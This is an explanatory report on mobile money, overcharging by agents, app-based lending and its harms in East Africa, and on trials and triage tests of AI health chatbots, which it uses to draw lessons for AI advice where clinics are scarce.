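*Mobile Money as a Stepping Stone to Financial Inclusion* (Agarwal and Assenova, 2023) tested whether mobile money helps people borrow from banks, credit unions and microfinance lenders. It used surveys of 151,771 people in 78 countries, about half interviewed in 2014 and half in 2017. Between those years, 13 of the countries changed their rules to let companies other than banks run mobile money services.

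Agarwal and Assenova used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the reforming countries with the change elsewhere. If borrowing rose from 10% to 13% in the reforming countries and from 10% to 11% elsewhere, for example, the researchers would attribute the extra two points to the reforms. In the actual data, the reforms were associated with a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the share of people who had borrowed from a formal lender, or 2.1 points when the researchers compared people of similar income, age, sex and education. About 11% had borrowed before the reforms, so this was an increase of roughly a fifth.

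Their explanation is that mobile money payment records give lenders information about people who have no credit history. A former M-PESA manager told them that the data used to score borrowers included more than 100 variables.

The result is plausible but less precise than the huge sample suggests, because the rules changed in only 13 countries and anything else that happened there in those years could have affected borrowing. Agarwal and Assenova could check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel for only one earlier period, 2011 to 2014. They also report larger percentage gains for women and the poorest fifth, but these come from dividing the same 2.4 points by lower starting rates, so they don't show that either group gained more. More borrowing also isn't always good for borrowers, as the later spread of expensive phone loans showed.

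### Overcharging by agents in Ghana

Mobile money technology could reliably move money across a country, but agents could still cheat customers at the counter. Annan measured how often they did in 2019 by recruiting local residents to pose as customers in 130 villages and towns in eastern Ghana. Agents overcharged them in 22% of 663 transactions, by an average of 3.3 cedis, or 82% of the official fee. The average agent earned about 23 cedis a day in commission, so overcharging a few customers could add a lot to a day's income.

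Customers could easily tell whether their money had arrived but often didn't know what the transfer should have cost. The official fee was 1% for most transactions, or 2 cedis on a transfer of 200. When tested on these fees, the typical customer answered correctly 42% of the time and the typical agent 80%. In credence-goods terms, customers lacked verifiability for the price. Overcharging was less common in transactions such as opening an account, where customers had to confirm more of the steps themselves.

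Fifty-nine percent of customers believed an agent had overcharged them at some point. Annan interprets this as an exaggerated fear because the true rate was 22%, but that rate is per transaction. At 22%, someone who made four transactions would have a 63% chance of being overcharged at least once, so customers may have been quite realistic.

Annan then divided the 130 places at random into four groups:

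- In 31, the researchers taught customers the official prices.
- In 32, they gave customers a free phone number for reporting overcharging to the provider or the authorities.
- In 35, they did both.
- In the remaining 32, they provided neither.

The researchers visited three times over two months and told agents what customers had learned. If customers reported an agent, the agent could get a warning or lose their business licence.

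About eight months later, undercover customers tested the agents again. Overcharging was 21 percentage points (72%) lower across the three treated groups than in the untreated places, which implies rates of about 8% and 29% of transactions. Giving customers either the prices or the phone number helped, but giving them both worked best. Agents whose customers had received no information also overcharged less if they worked in the same village as an agent whose customers had.

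Agents earned more as well. Customers used mobile money more, and agents' sales in the treated places rose by 52%. Annan argues that agents hadn't already stopped cheating because honest agents couldn't prove they were honest, so customers distrusted everyone and each agent gained by overcharging. This fits the laboratory evidence that reputation works better when customers can verify what they got.

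Competition also helped. *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*, a summary by the poverty research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes a second experiment in rural Ghana. Researchers brought one new agent to some villages and three to others, and misconduct fell by 50%. Unlike the advisers in the credence-goods example, mobile money agents all sell the same transfer, so they can more easily compete by treating customers fairly.

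### Fraud and complaints today

Fraud now seems to be a bigger problem than overcharging in much of East Africa. In 2025, IPA interviewed users of mobile money and similar services in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. The results are in *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025), *Uganda 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (IPA, 2026) and *Tanzania 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (IPA, 2026).

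| Share of users | Kenya | Uganda | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid an extra fee in their last agent transaction | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| Experienced an attempted fraud in the past year | 70% | 61% | 86% |
| Lost money to fraud in the past year | 14% | 9% | 6% |

The interviewers recruited people in markets, so the samples are not nationally representative. In Kenya, half the respondents lived in cities, compared with a quarter of all users. The fee figures also depend on customers noticing that they had paid too much, and the Ghanaian customers often couldn't tell.

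Fraudsters in Kenya mostly call or send text messages. Many pretend to work for the provider, and a common trick is to ask the victim to reverse a payment that never happened. A PIN doesn't prevent this because victims authorise the payment themselves. The median loss was $19, and most Kenyan respondents said they would struggle to raise $100 in a month.

Users also lose money through simple mistakes. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* found that 9.8% of mobile money users had lost money, and 70% of the losses came from sending money to someone by accident. Of the users Blackmon and colleagues interviewed, 80% had sent money to a wrong number at least once, although 89% said their service had an extra check before they could pay a new number.

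In Ghana, reported fraud cases at banks and payment companies rose by 48%, from 16,733 in 2024 to 24,778 in 2025. *75 Bank staff dismissed as fraud cases surge 48%* (Graphic Online) attributes the increase almost entirely to payment service providers, the category that includes mobile money companies. *Collective action key to tackling financial sector fraud* (Ntow, 2026) says banks reported fewer cases than before. The total amount at risk stayed at about 100 million cedis, so the average case became smaller. Better reporting may explain some of the increase.

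Many victims don't complain, and those who do often don't get their money back. Among Kenyans who had lost money through fraud, unexpected fees or poor service in the past year, 43% sought redress. Among people who sought redress over lost money, 41% recovered some or all of it. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate that fewer than one in five got anything back. More than a third of complainants also had to spend money on calls or travel, averaging about $3, a large share of a $19 loss.

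The record is similar in Uganda, where providers resolved only about 40% of complaints from customers who had lost money, according to a 2022 study cited in *Navigating the pitfalls*, from the UN's development finance agency for poor countries (UNCDF). Kenyan banks do better. The Central Bank of Kenya found that 70.7% of bank customers who had a problem said it was successfully resolved, the highest share for any kind of provider.

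### Why these failures were possible to find and reduce

When mobile money stood in for banks, its failures were unusually easy to find. Each transfer leaves a record with an amount, a time and two phone numbers, so a customer who pays the wrong person can prove it. Losses are in money, so researchers can add them up and a company can refund them. Annan could measure cheating by comparing what agents charged with an official price list, and the phone number customers could call was effective because someone at the other end could punish an agent. Central banks could also require companies to keep customers' money separate and report fraud.

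An AI adviser's provider may have a record of a conversation about a child's fever that is as complete as a mobile money company's record of a transfer. But the record would not show what was wrong with the child, and the advice can't be checked against an official answer the way a transfer fee can be checked against the official price. If the child gets worse, a refund won't repair the harm. Judging by Kenya's complaint figures, compensation would be hard to get even if the error were obvious. Most people who lose mobile money there get nothing back, even though the payment is recorded and the central bank supervises the company.

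## App-based lending and the harms that followed

Mobile money companies record every payment, and lenders soon began using those records. App-based lending, also called digital credit, consists of small, short-term, high-interest loans that software approves automatically and borrowers receive by phone. Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched the best-known early service, M-Shwari, in 2012. By 2024, about a third of Kenyan adults and 22% of adults in Uganda and Ghana were borrowing from a mobile money provider, according to Carboni's *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit*, published by the mobile industry body GSMA.

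Many of these borrowers had no bank that would lend to them. In sub-Saharan Africa, 70% of adults borrowed in 2024, but only 12% used a formal lender of any kind. The rest relied on relatives, friends, savings groups and moneylenders.

### One loan from start to finish

Kutchova, a loan that the phone company Airtel offers in Malawi with money from FDH Bank, is unusually well documented. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2024), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, combined Airtel's own loan records with phone surveys after Airtel relaunched the product in July 2019. A typical loan went like this:

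1. Airtel gives a scoring firm the customer's mobile money history, which must cover at least six months.
2. The firm's software predicts how profitable the customer would be and turns the prediction into a score. In 2019 it scored 590,000 people, and about 44,000 reached the pass mark of 834. The bank's limited funds determined where that mark fell.
3. The customer requests a loan from a menu on the phone, and the money arrives in their mobile money account without an interview. Most could borrow only 1,000 kwacha, about $1.40.
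4. Airtel adds a fee of 10%, so the borrower owes 1,100 kwacha after 15 days.
5. If the borrower misses the deadline, even by a few minutes, Airtel adds 12.5% of the loan. It adds another 10% after 15 more days, which brings the debt to 1,325 kwacha.
6. Airtel collects by taking money from the borrower's account, after it has added the late fee. The borrower cannot get another Kutchova loan until the debt is paid.
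7. Airtel warns late payers that it will report them to a credit bureau, a company that tells lenders who has failed to repay. As of January 2023 it apparently hadn't reported anyone.

The Kenyan lender M-Shwari reports borrowers who have not repaid within 120 days, according to *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022).

Lenders that don't partner with a phone company need another source of data. Tala and Branch, two American startups that entered Kenya in 2014 and 2015, built smartphone apps that collect data from the borrower's phone. In *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) describe nine months of fieldwork among credit-scoring companies in Nairobi. Many of the people they met considered software that reads a user's text messages the best source available. A lender can use M-PESA's confirmation messages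 to reconstruct what a customer spends on food, electricity and medicine.

### What the loan costs

A 10% fee on a 15-day loan amounts to about 243% a year without compounding, because a year contains about 24.3 such periods (365 ÷ 15). If a borrower could keep rolling the debt and its fee into a new loan, the compound rate would exceed 900%. Borrowers who miss the deadline pay much more.

| When the borrower repays | Total fee | Length of loan | Yearly rate without compounding |
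|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 10% | 15 days | 243% |
| Minutes after the deadline | 22.5% | 15 days | 548% |
| Just over 15 days late | 32.5% | 30 days | 395% |

Borrowers who want cash also pay an agent's withdrawal fee, about 8% on a loan this small.

Yearly rates can exaggerate the burden, because the fee on a 1,000-kwacha loan is 14 cents and borrowers don't plan to owe it for a year. Someone who needs painkillers today may reasonably pay 14 cents to avoid waiting until payday. High fees also cover losses. Carboni notes that lenders commonly plan for 30% to 40% of borrowers to default. If 30% repaid nothing, the others would have to pay back 143 kwacha for every 100 they borrowed for the lender to break even.

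Airtel's handling of the late fee is harder to defend. Its published terms gave the fee as 2.5%, and the menu where customers requested a loan didn't mention one. First-time borrowers learned the real figure, 12.5%, from a text message about a day before the deadline. Brailovskaya and colleagues, who were working with Airtel, discovered the higher fee only when they analysed the loan records. Among borrowers they surveyed, 29% knew the basic fee, 47% knew when the loan was due and 46% knew that a late fee existed.

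Borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time. They repaid another 47% in full but late, repaid 4% in part and never repaid the other 11%. About a fifth of the overdue loans were settled within a day because the money was already in the borrower's account. These borrowers paid 12.5% for missing a deadline they could have met by pressing a few buttons.

Airtel and its bank depended on such mistakes to make money. On average they got back 105% of what they lent. If late payers had owed only the basic 10% fee, the same repayment pattern would have returned about 95%. Brailovskaya and colleagues point out that the ideal customer for such a lender can afford to repay but doesn't pay attention to fees. A scoring system that predicts profit could learn to select such customers.

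### What the welfare studies found

Even a loan with high prices and hidden fees may leave a borrower better off if the alternative is a missed meal or a costlier loan. Brailovskaya and colleagues tested whether borrowers ended up worse off using a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. People needed a score of at least 834 on Airtel's scale to borrow, and those who scored 833 were otherwise nearly identical to those who scored 834. Any sudden difference between the groups is therefore probably an effect of the loans.

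The researchers surveyed 3,996 people who scored between 827 and 842. Just above the cut-off, 34% more people borrowed from Kutchova, and the share satisfied with their finances was 12 percentage points higher than the 55% among those who could not borrow. Access had no clear effect on other debts or on an index of financial security that covered food, school fees and medical bills. Only 12% of borrowers said they had ever regretted a loan.

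The gain in satisfaction is surprisingly large, given that access raised total borrowing by about $2 over nine months. The raw gap between the groups was only 5 points (60% against 55%), and the 12-point estimate depends on the trend lines the researchers fitted on each side of the cut-off. It is safer to conclude that access did no visible harm to borrowers' perceived well-being.

In the same study, the researchers tried to reduce late payment by teaching people the terms. They randomly assigned 26,467 newly eligible customers to four groups. The first was offered a 15-minute automated phone lesson about fees, deadlines and alternatives such as savings, followed by three text messages. The second received only the texts, the third received a short call that mentioned the product without explaining it, and the fourth received nothing.

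About half of those offered the lesson took it, and knowledge of the 10% fee rose by 18 percentage points from about 30%. But people offered the lesson were no more likely to repay a given loan on time. Over nine months, the share among them who took a loan rose by 1.9 points from 40.6%, and the share in default rose by 1.6 points from 19.7%. The text messages alone had no clear effect on knowledge, borrowing or default.

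Many borrowers had apparently overestimated the cost of the loans, as 65% of those who completed the lesson later said it had made Kutchova seem cheaper than they had thought. The lesson also understated the late fee, because the researchers had copied the figure from Airtel's published terms. Chance may explain part of the increase in borrowing, since the group offered the lesson was already borrowing more before the lesson began. The researchers adjusted for this, but the evidence that the lesson failed to improve repayment is still stronger than the evidence that it increased borrowing or default.

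*Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria with Branch. Branch's loans there usually lasted 28 days and cost 15% to 22% a month. It charged no late fee but refused further loans to people who defaulted. The trial enrolled 46,937 new applicants in 2019 and 2020. Branch approved half of them whatever their credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and judged the rest by its usual standard. It also randomly set each approved applicant's maximum first loan, from 1,000 to 13,000 naira (about $3 to $35).

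About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 applicants by phone. Among people whom Branch would normally have rejected, automatic approval raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to above about 61% of it. Most of the gain came from fewer symptoms of depression. Approval had no significant effect on income, spending, the ability to cope with shocks or women's economic power, and the researchers could rule out large effects in either direction.

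Larger loan offers made no difference to well-being, though they probably would have if the money itself made people happier. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that borrowers may value knowing they can get a little cash in an emergency. Their estimate of the effect on well-being is more than twice the average effect of cash-transfer programmes on mental health, even though those programmes give people far more money and don't ask for it back. The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on its size. The timing may also have made the loans look more beneficial, because when the researchers called, borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received.

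Robinson and colleagues reviewed eight studies of digital credit, three of which measured borrowers' welfare rigorously. None of the three found a statistically significant harm, and one, on M-Shwari in Kenya, found that access to credit helped households cope with unexpected losses of income.

### Blacklists, harvested contacts and public shaming

Outside these studies, borrowers described much worse treatment. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya’s unregulated digital lenders must go it alone* recounts complaints that lenders harassed late payers and messaged their phone contacts about the debt. Mwesigwa and colleagues quote digital lending scholars who describe apps that "give you money gently, and then they come for your neck". An app that asks to read a borrower's contacts when deciding on a loan can keep the list and use it to collect the debt. The lender can then tell an employer, a pastor or a former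 partner about a debt of a few dollars.

In a similar crisis in India, unlicensed apps used aggressive collection tactics so widely that the Reserve Bank of India had many of them banned from Google's app store, according to Brailovskaya and colleagues. Carboni describes unregulated lenders across low- and middle-income countries misusing customers' data and collecting debts aggressively, and cites Nigeria's new lending rules as one response. Complaints and press reports like these establish that lenders abused borrowers, but not how many borrowers were affected. The public evidence is more detailed for Kenya than for Nigeria or India.

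By April 2020, credit bureaus had negatively listed 3.2 million Kenyans (recorded them as failing to repay), according to a report cited by Techpoint Africa. That would be about one in 16 Kenyans of all ages. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* gives the same figure and links most of the defaults to mobile loans. Mwesigwa and colleagues give a lower total for 2020, 2.6 million, and report that about 15% of those people owed less than $2, which would be nearly 400,000 people.

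Lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing who hasn't repaid, so a listing isn't an abuse in itself. But it doesn't distinguish borrowers who had bad luck from those who were dishonest. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* notes that many people default after a temporary shock and then lose access to credit they could later repay.

### How good averages can coexist with severe harm

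The welfare studies and the complaints can both be right. Suppose lenders shame 2% of borrowers so badly that their well-being falls by two standard deviations, which would be a disaster for each of them. The average across all borrowers would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, a small fraction of the gain Björkegren and colleagues measured. A survey of 1,618 people could easily fail to detect a drop that small.

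The studies also covered lenders and borrowers among whom severe harm was less likely. Researchers need lenders to share their records, and a company that harasses its customers is unlikely to agree. Robinson and colleagues note that the lenders in their review were mostly major companies, and that fraudulent apps were common elsewhere. The borrowers were also relatively well off. Their average schooling ranged from 10.8 to 14.2 years across the studies, compared with national averages of 4.7 years in Malawi and 6.7 in Nigeria.

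Studies could also miss the participants most at risk. In Nigeria, the researchers invited applicants by text message and called those who replied, and the final sample was about 3% of everyone in the trial. Someone hiding from debt collectors seems less likely to answer a stranger's message about loans. People who had received automatic approval responded at a slightly lower rate. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can recover the experiences of people who never spoke to them. In Malawi, if Airtel listed nobody with a credit bureau, no study of Kutchova could have detected the harm of being listed.

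The small size of the loans studied also limits the evidence. In half of the welfare studies that Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* summarises, the average loan was under $3. The average digital loan in Kenya has since reached 16,341 shillings (roughly $125), according to Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341*. A debt of that size can hurt a household in ways that a loan under $3 can't, so the studies' findings may not apply to it.

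### What regulators did

Kenya's first measures dealt with data and credit records. Its Data Protection Act of 2019 created a commissioner to hear complaints about the misuse of personal information. In April 2020, after many complaints about loan apps, the central bank barred unregulated lenders from submitting borrowers' names to credit bureaus. It also suspended new listings for six months if the loans had gone bad since the start of that month, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Expiry of the Suspension of the Listing of Negative Credit Information*. A second suspension covered smaller loans that fell into arrears in the year from October 2021. Neither suspension removed the records of people who had defaulted earlier.

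Parliament gave the central bank power to license and regulate digital lenders in 2021, and detailed regulations took effect in April 2022, ten years after M-Shwari's launch. According to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), the rules were meant to address the high cost of loans, unethical debt collection and the abuse of personal information. Parliament widened the law in 2024 to cover other lenders that don't take deposits. In May 2026 the central bank was still preparing regulations for the wider law, which would add an enforceable code of conduct. The statement's cost-benefit analysis of these regulations is careless. It concludes that they will affect only banks that break banking law, but they are for lenders that aren't banks.

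By July 2026, Kenya's central bank had licensed 252 digital lenders out of more than 800 applicants (Kipkemoi, *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders*, 2026). It was still asking the public to report unlicensed apps (Kamau, *CBK Urges Kenyans to Report Illegal Loan Apps*, 2026). Outstanding digital loans still doubled in a year, reaching 153.8 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) in June 2026 (The Rio Times, *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year*, 2026).

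These numbers don't show whether abuse fell. The central bank can now punish a licensed lender that shames its customers. But lending may have grown faster than supervision, and the worst operators have the least reason to apply for a licence. Mwesigwa and colleagues found companies still collecting data from text messages in 2025, six years after the data protection law. The central bank says many challenges continued after the 2022 rules, but does not say how common harassment remains.

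Kenya's government also tried lending to people directly. Its Hustler Fund, which opened in November 2022, offers digital loans to young people and small businesses that banks don't serve. More than 68% of its lending has gone bad, the highest rate in the country according to Mwesigwa and colleagues. Removing the profit motive evidently didn't stop people from borrowing money they couldn't or wouldn't repay.

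Nigeria's consumer protection agency began registering loan apps in 2022. In 2025 the country introduced fuller rules for digital consumer lending, with fines of up to 100 million naira for misconduct. In September 2022 India's central bank issued guidelines that barred the apps of regulated lenders from reading borrowers' contact lists. Apps with no licensed lender behind them can ignore such guidelines, so removing them from app stores may protect borrowers more. It is unclear whether harassment has fallen in either country, partly because victims who are ashamed of a debt are reluctant to report what happened.

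### How far the comparison with AI advice holds

Loan apps and AI advisers both give answers within seconds to people who would have to wait for a bank or clinic. For loans, the speed itself may be a problem. Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment in Mexico in which borrowers who had to wait longer for their money were more likely to repay it. A similar delay might help someone who is about to stop taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice, but it would be dangerous when a parent is asking about a child who is struggling to breathe.

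Users of lending apps and AI advisers also agree to things they don't understand. A regulator can at least check a loan's late fee against the published price, as it can with the fee for a mobile money transfer. But explaining loan terms to borrowers didn't lead them to repay on time, which is a reason to doubt that a notice saying a chatbot can make mistakes will protect many of its users, although warnings about money and medical errors may work differently.

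Regulators were slow to deal with loan apps, partly because the apps fell between laws for banks and laws for phone companies. An AI adviser falls into a similar gap if it answers medical questions without being a clinic. ChatGPT became public only in November 2022, so it is too early to know whether effective rules for AI advice will take as long as Kenya's lending rules did.

AI providers are less likely than app-based lenders to exploit their users deliberately, at least where advertisers and sponsors don't influence the advice. A lender takes its income directly from the borrower, and Airtel earned most from people who paid late. An AI provider usually earns nothing extra when its chatbot misjudges a rash, and it has no debts to collect by threatening to embarrass people.

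A lender loses money when it makes a bad enough decision. In July 2019, an Airtel advertising campaign produced more than 2,000 loans in one day, about twice the usual weekly number. Those borrowers repaid less than they had received, which gave Airtel a financial reason not to repeat the campaign. An AI provider gets no such financial signal when its chatbot wrongly reassures a parent.

Lenders track defaults because they need to know who owes them money, so researchers could calculate that 11% of Kutchova loans were never repaid, and Kenyans could argue about millions of listed borrowers. These records still miss some harm, since they count a family that skips meals to repay on time as a success. Nobody routinely counts people who followed AI advice and stayed at home when they should have gone to hospital, or who missed a court deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date. A trial that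 finds AI advice helpful on average could overlook these people as easily as the lending studies could overlook borrowers in hiding, unless its researchers trace participants who stop answering and report the worst outcomes separately.

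## AI health advice where doctors are scarce

Researchers have tested AI health advice in three arrangements, which differ in how much of a clinic remains around the AI.

| Arrangement | What the AI has to go on | Who decides what to do | Who could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient alone with a chatbot | What the patient types | The patient | Only the patient |
| A patient texting a chatbot linked to nurses | What the patient types | The patient, with a nurse's advice if the message looks urgent | A nurse, if the software passes the message on or an audit finds it |
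| A clinician whose notes an AI checks | The clinician's notes, including measurements and test results | The clinician | The clinician and the AI can each catch the other's errors |

A parent asking a general chatbot about a feverish child is an example of the first arrangement. Researchers have run large trials of the other two in Kenya.

### A patient alone with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 British adults online and gave them written scenarios to act out. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they were considering.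 Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge.

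When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

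Despite these results, a chatbot may still be useful to someone with no other source of help. The control group could search the web, unlike a person with a basic phone and no internet connection. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part. Someone who is ill can notice symptoms that no script mentions and has a stronger reason to keep asking, though pain and fear could make their messages less clear.

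### Where the conversations broke down

A model given all the facts would have named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. In conversation with participants, the models did so in about 69 cases. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer in fewer than 35. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

The first loss happened largely because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to tell them. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

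The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Many users had the right answer on their screens but couldn't recognise it, which is a small-scale example of the credence-good problem.

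The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

The usual ways of testing medical AI didn't predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a topic, while people using it for a scenario on that topic scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that acted as patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and the scenarios they did worst on were mostly different. A provider that relies on exams and simulated patients could therefore release a chatbot without noticing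 that people struggle to use it.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now out of date. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. The second loss is harder to predict because it depends on both the answer and what users do with it. A chatbot that gave one clear recommendation might help more than one that listed possibilities, if the recommendation was right. The trial is good evidence that a model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically reach the user, but its percentages are not failure rates for the chatbots people use in late 2026.

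### Triage tests of newer models

In many tests of newer models, researchers write a case, send it to the model and grade the reply, without involving human users. These tests can measure triage, which is deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should go. Under-triage, or recommending less urgent care than the person needs, can kill. Over-triage mostly wastes time and money, though a family living a day's travel from a clinic can lose a considerable amount of both.

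The best-known test concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 cases and sent each one in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, typically by telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

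That figure represents 33 errors in 64 answers, all from just four cases. Two cases described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health got the urgency right in all 128 answers. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, reports the "more than half" result without mentioning that it came from four cases.

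The asthma errors still suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises well-known emergencies more reliably than illnesses that are dangerous because of how they are progressing. It identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing lungs, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

The format of the test also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six early-2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same cases in several formats. It left out ChatGPT Health because OpenAI doesn't offer it in Australia, where the researchers work. On the four emergency cases, the models' under-triage rate depended heavily on the format.

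| How the researchers presented the case | Share of emergency answers under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, model must choose a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, model must choose a letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, model answers freely | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks because every one of those answers recommended care on the same day. The graders counted them as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no step between that and "emergency department now". In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. Someone alone and short of breath might be less able to do this than someone with a relative and a thermometer to hand.

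In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it answered freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An under-triage rate measured in only one format is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot would fail a real patient.

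Two other tests of recent models found lower rates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 answers, or 5.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 16%. In these answers, the chatbots often recognised that a person was deteriorating severely but recommended urgent rather than emergency care because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent.

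*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examines how chatbots answer patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. The samples are small, but they suggest that the choice of chatbot matters, and someone who needs advice quickly has no easy way to know which one is safest.

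None of these tests measures how well a worried person can describe the problem and act on the reply, which is where participants in the Oxford-led trial had trouble. A model's score on tidy written cases is probably closer to its best possible performance with the public than to its actual performance.

### What a chatbot misses without an examination

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each of their cases in two versions, with and without findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much less accurate a chatbot is when nobody has examined the patient. In the clear-cut cases, ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency in 78% of answers with the findings and in 55% without them.

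Including clinical findings, such as test results, mostly helped people with minor illnesses. ChatGPT Health told a young man with a sore throat to stay at home in all 16 answers when it was given his negative throat swab and normal blood count. Without those results, it sent him to a doctor in 13 of 16 answers, which is of little use where there is no doctor. Across all the non-urgent cases, about 66% of answers were correct with findings and only 5% without. Findings didn't help in emergencies, where ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 56% of answers with findings and 47% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

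The opinions of friends and family can also influence the answer. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13% of answers when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% when they hadn't. Only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable. A clinician would hear the same opinions but could also examine the patient.

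ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs users in crisis to an American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 versions of five additional scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only 4 of them. For another patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when the case mentioned normal blood tests, which had no bearing on the danger.

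### A chatbot with nurses behind it

Passing a case from an AI to a human who can examine, decide or act is called escalation. PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, depends on it. The Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health runs the service, which began as a way to send appointment reminders. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the mothers started texting back with questions, at first fewer than 100 a day and now about 15,000. The service works like this:

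1. A woman enrols at a public clinic and starts to receive messages suited to her stage of pregnancy.
2. She texts a question from any phone, in English, Swahili or Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two.
3. The software works out what the message is about and how urgent it is.
4. If the message seems routine, she usually gets an automated reply.
5. If it seems urgent, as about 7% of messages do, it skips the AI and goes into a special queue for nurses. A nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her.

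Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to cover this queue around the clock and audit the automated replies. Seven per cent of 15,000 daily messages is 1,050 urgent ones, or about 44 an hour. If each nurse works 40 hours a week, about four are on duty at a time, and each has roughly six minutes per urgent message, with no time left for audits. The service evidently copes, perhaps because many of the flagged messages turn out to be minor, but it has little spare capacity. Even so, 18 nurses support an estimated 700,000 users a year, which is a remarkable number for so few staff.

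The greater danger is an urgent message that the software treats as routine. If 750 of the 15,000 daily messages (5%) were urgent and the software recognised 95% of those, it would miss about 38 a day. An audit might find some of these messages later, but a woman who is bleeding needs help within hours. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher whom NPR interviewed, said his first question about such a system would be what happens when it gets a message wrong.

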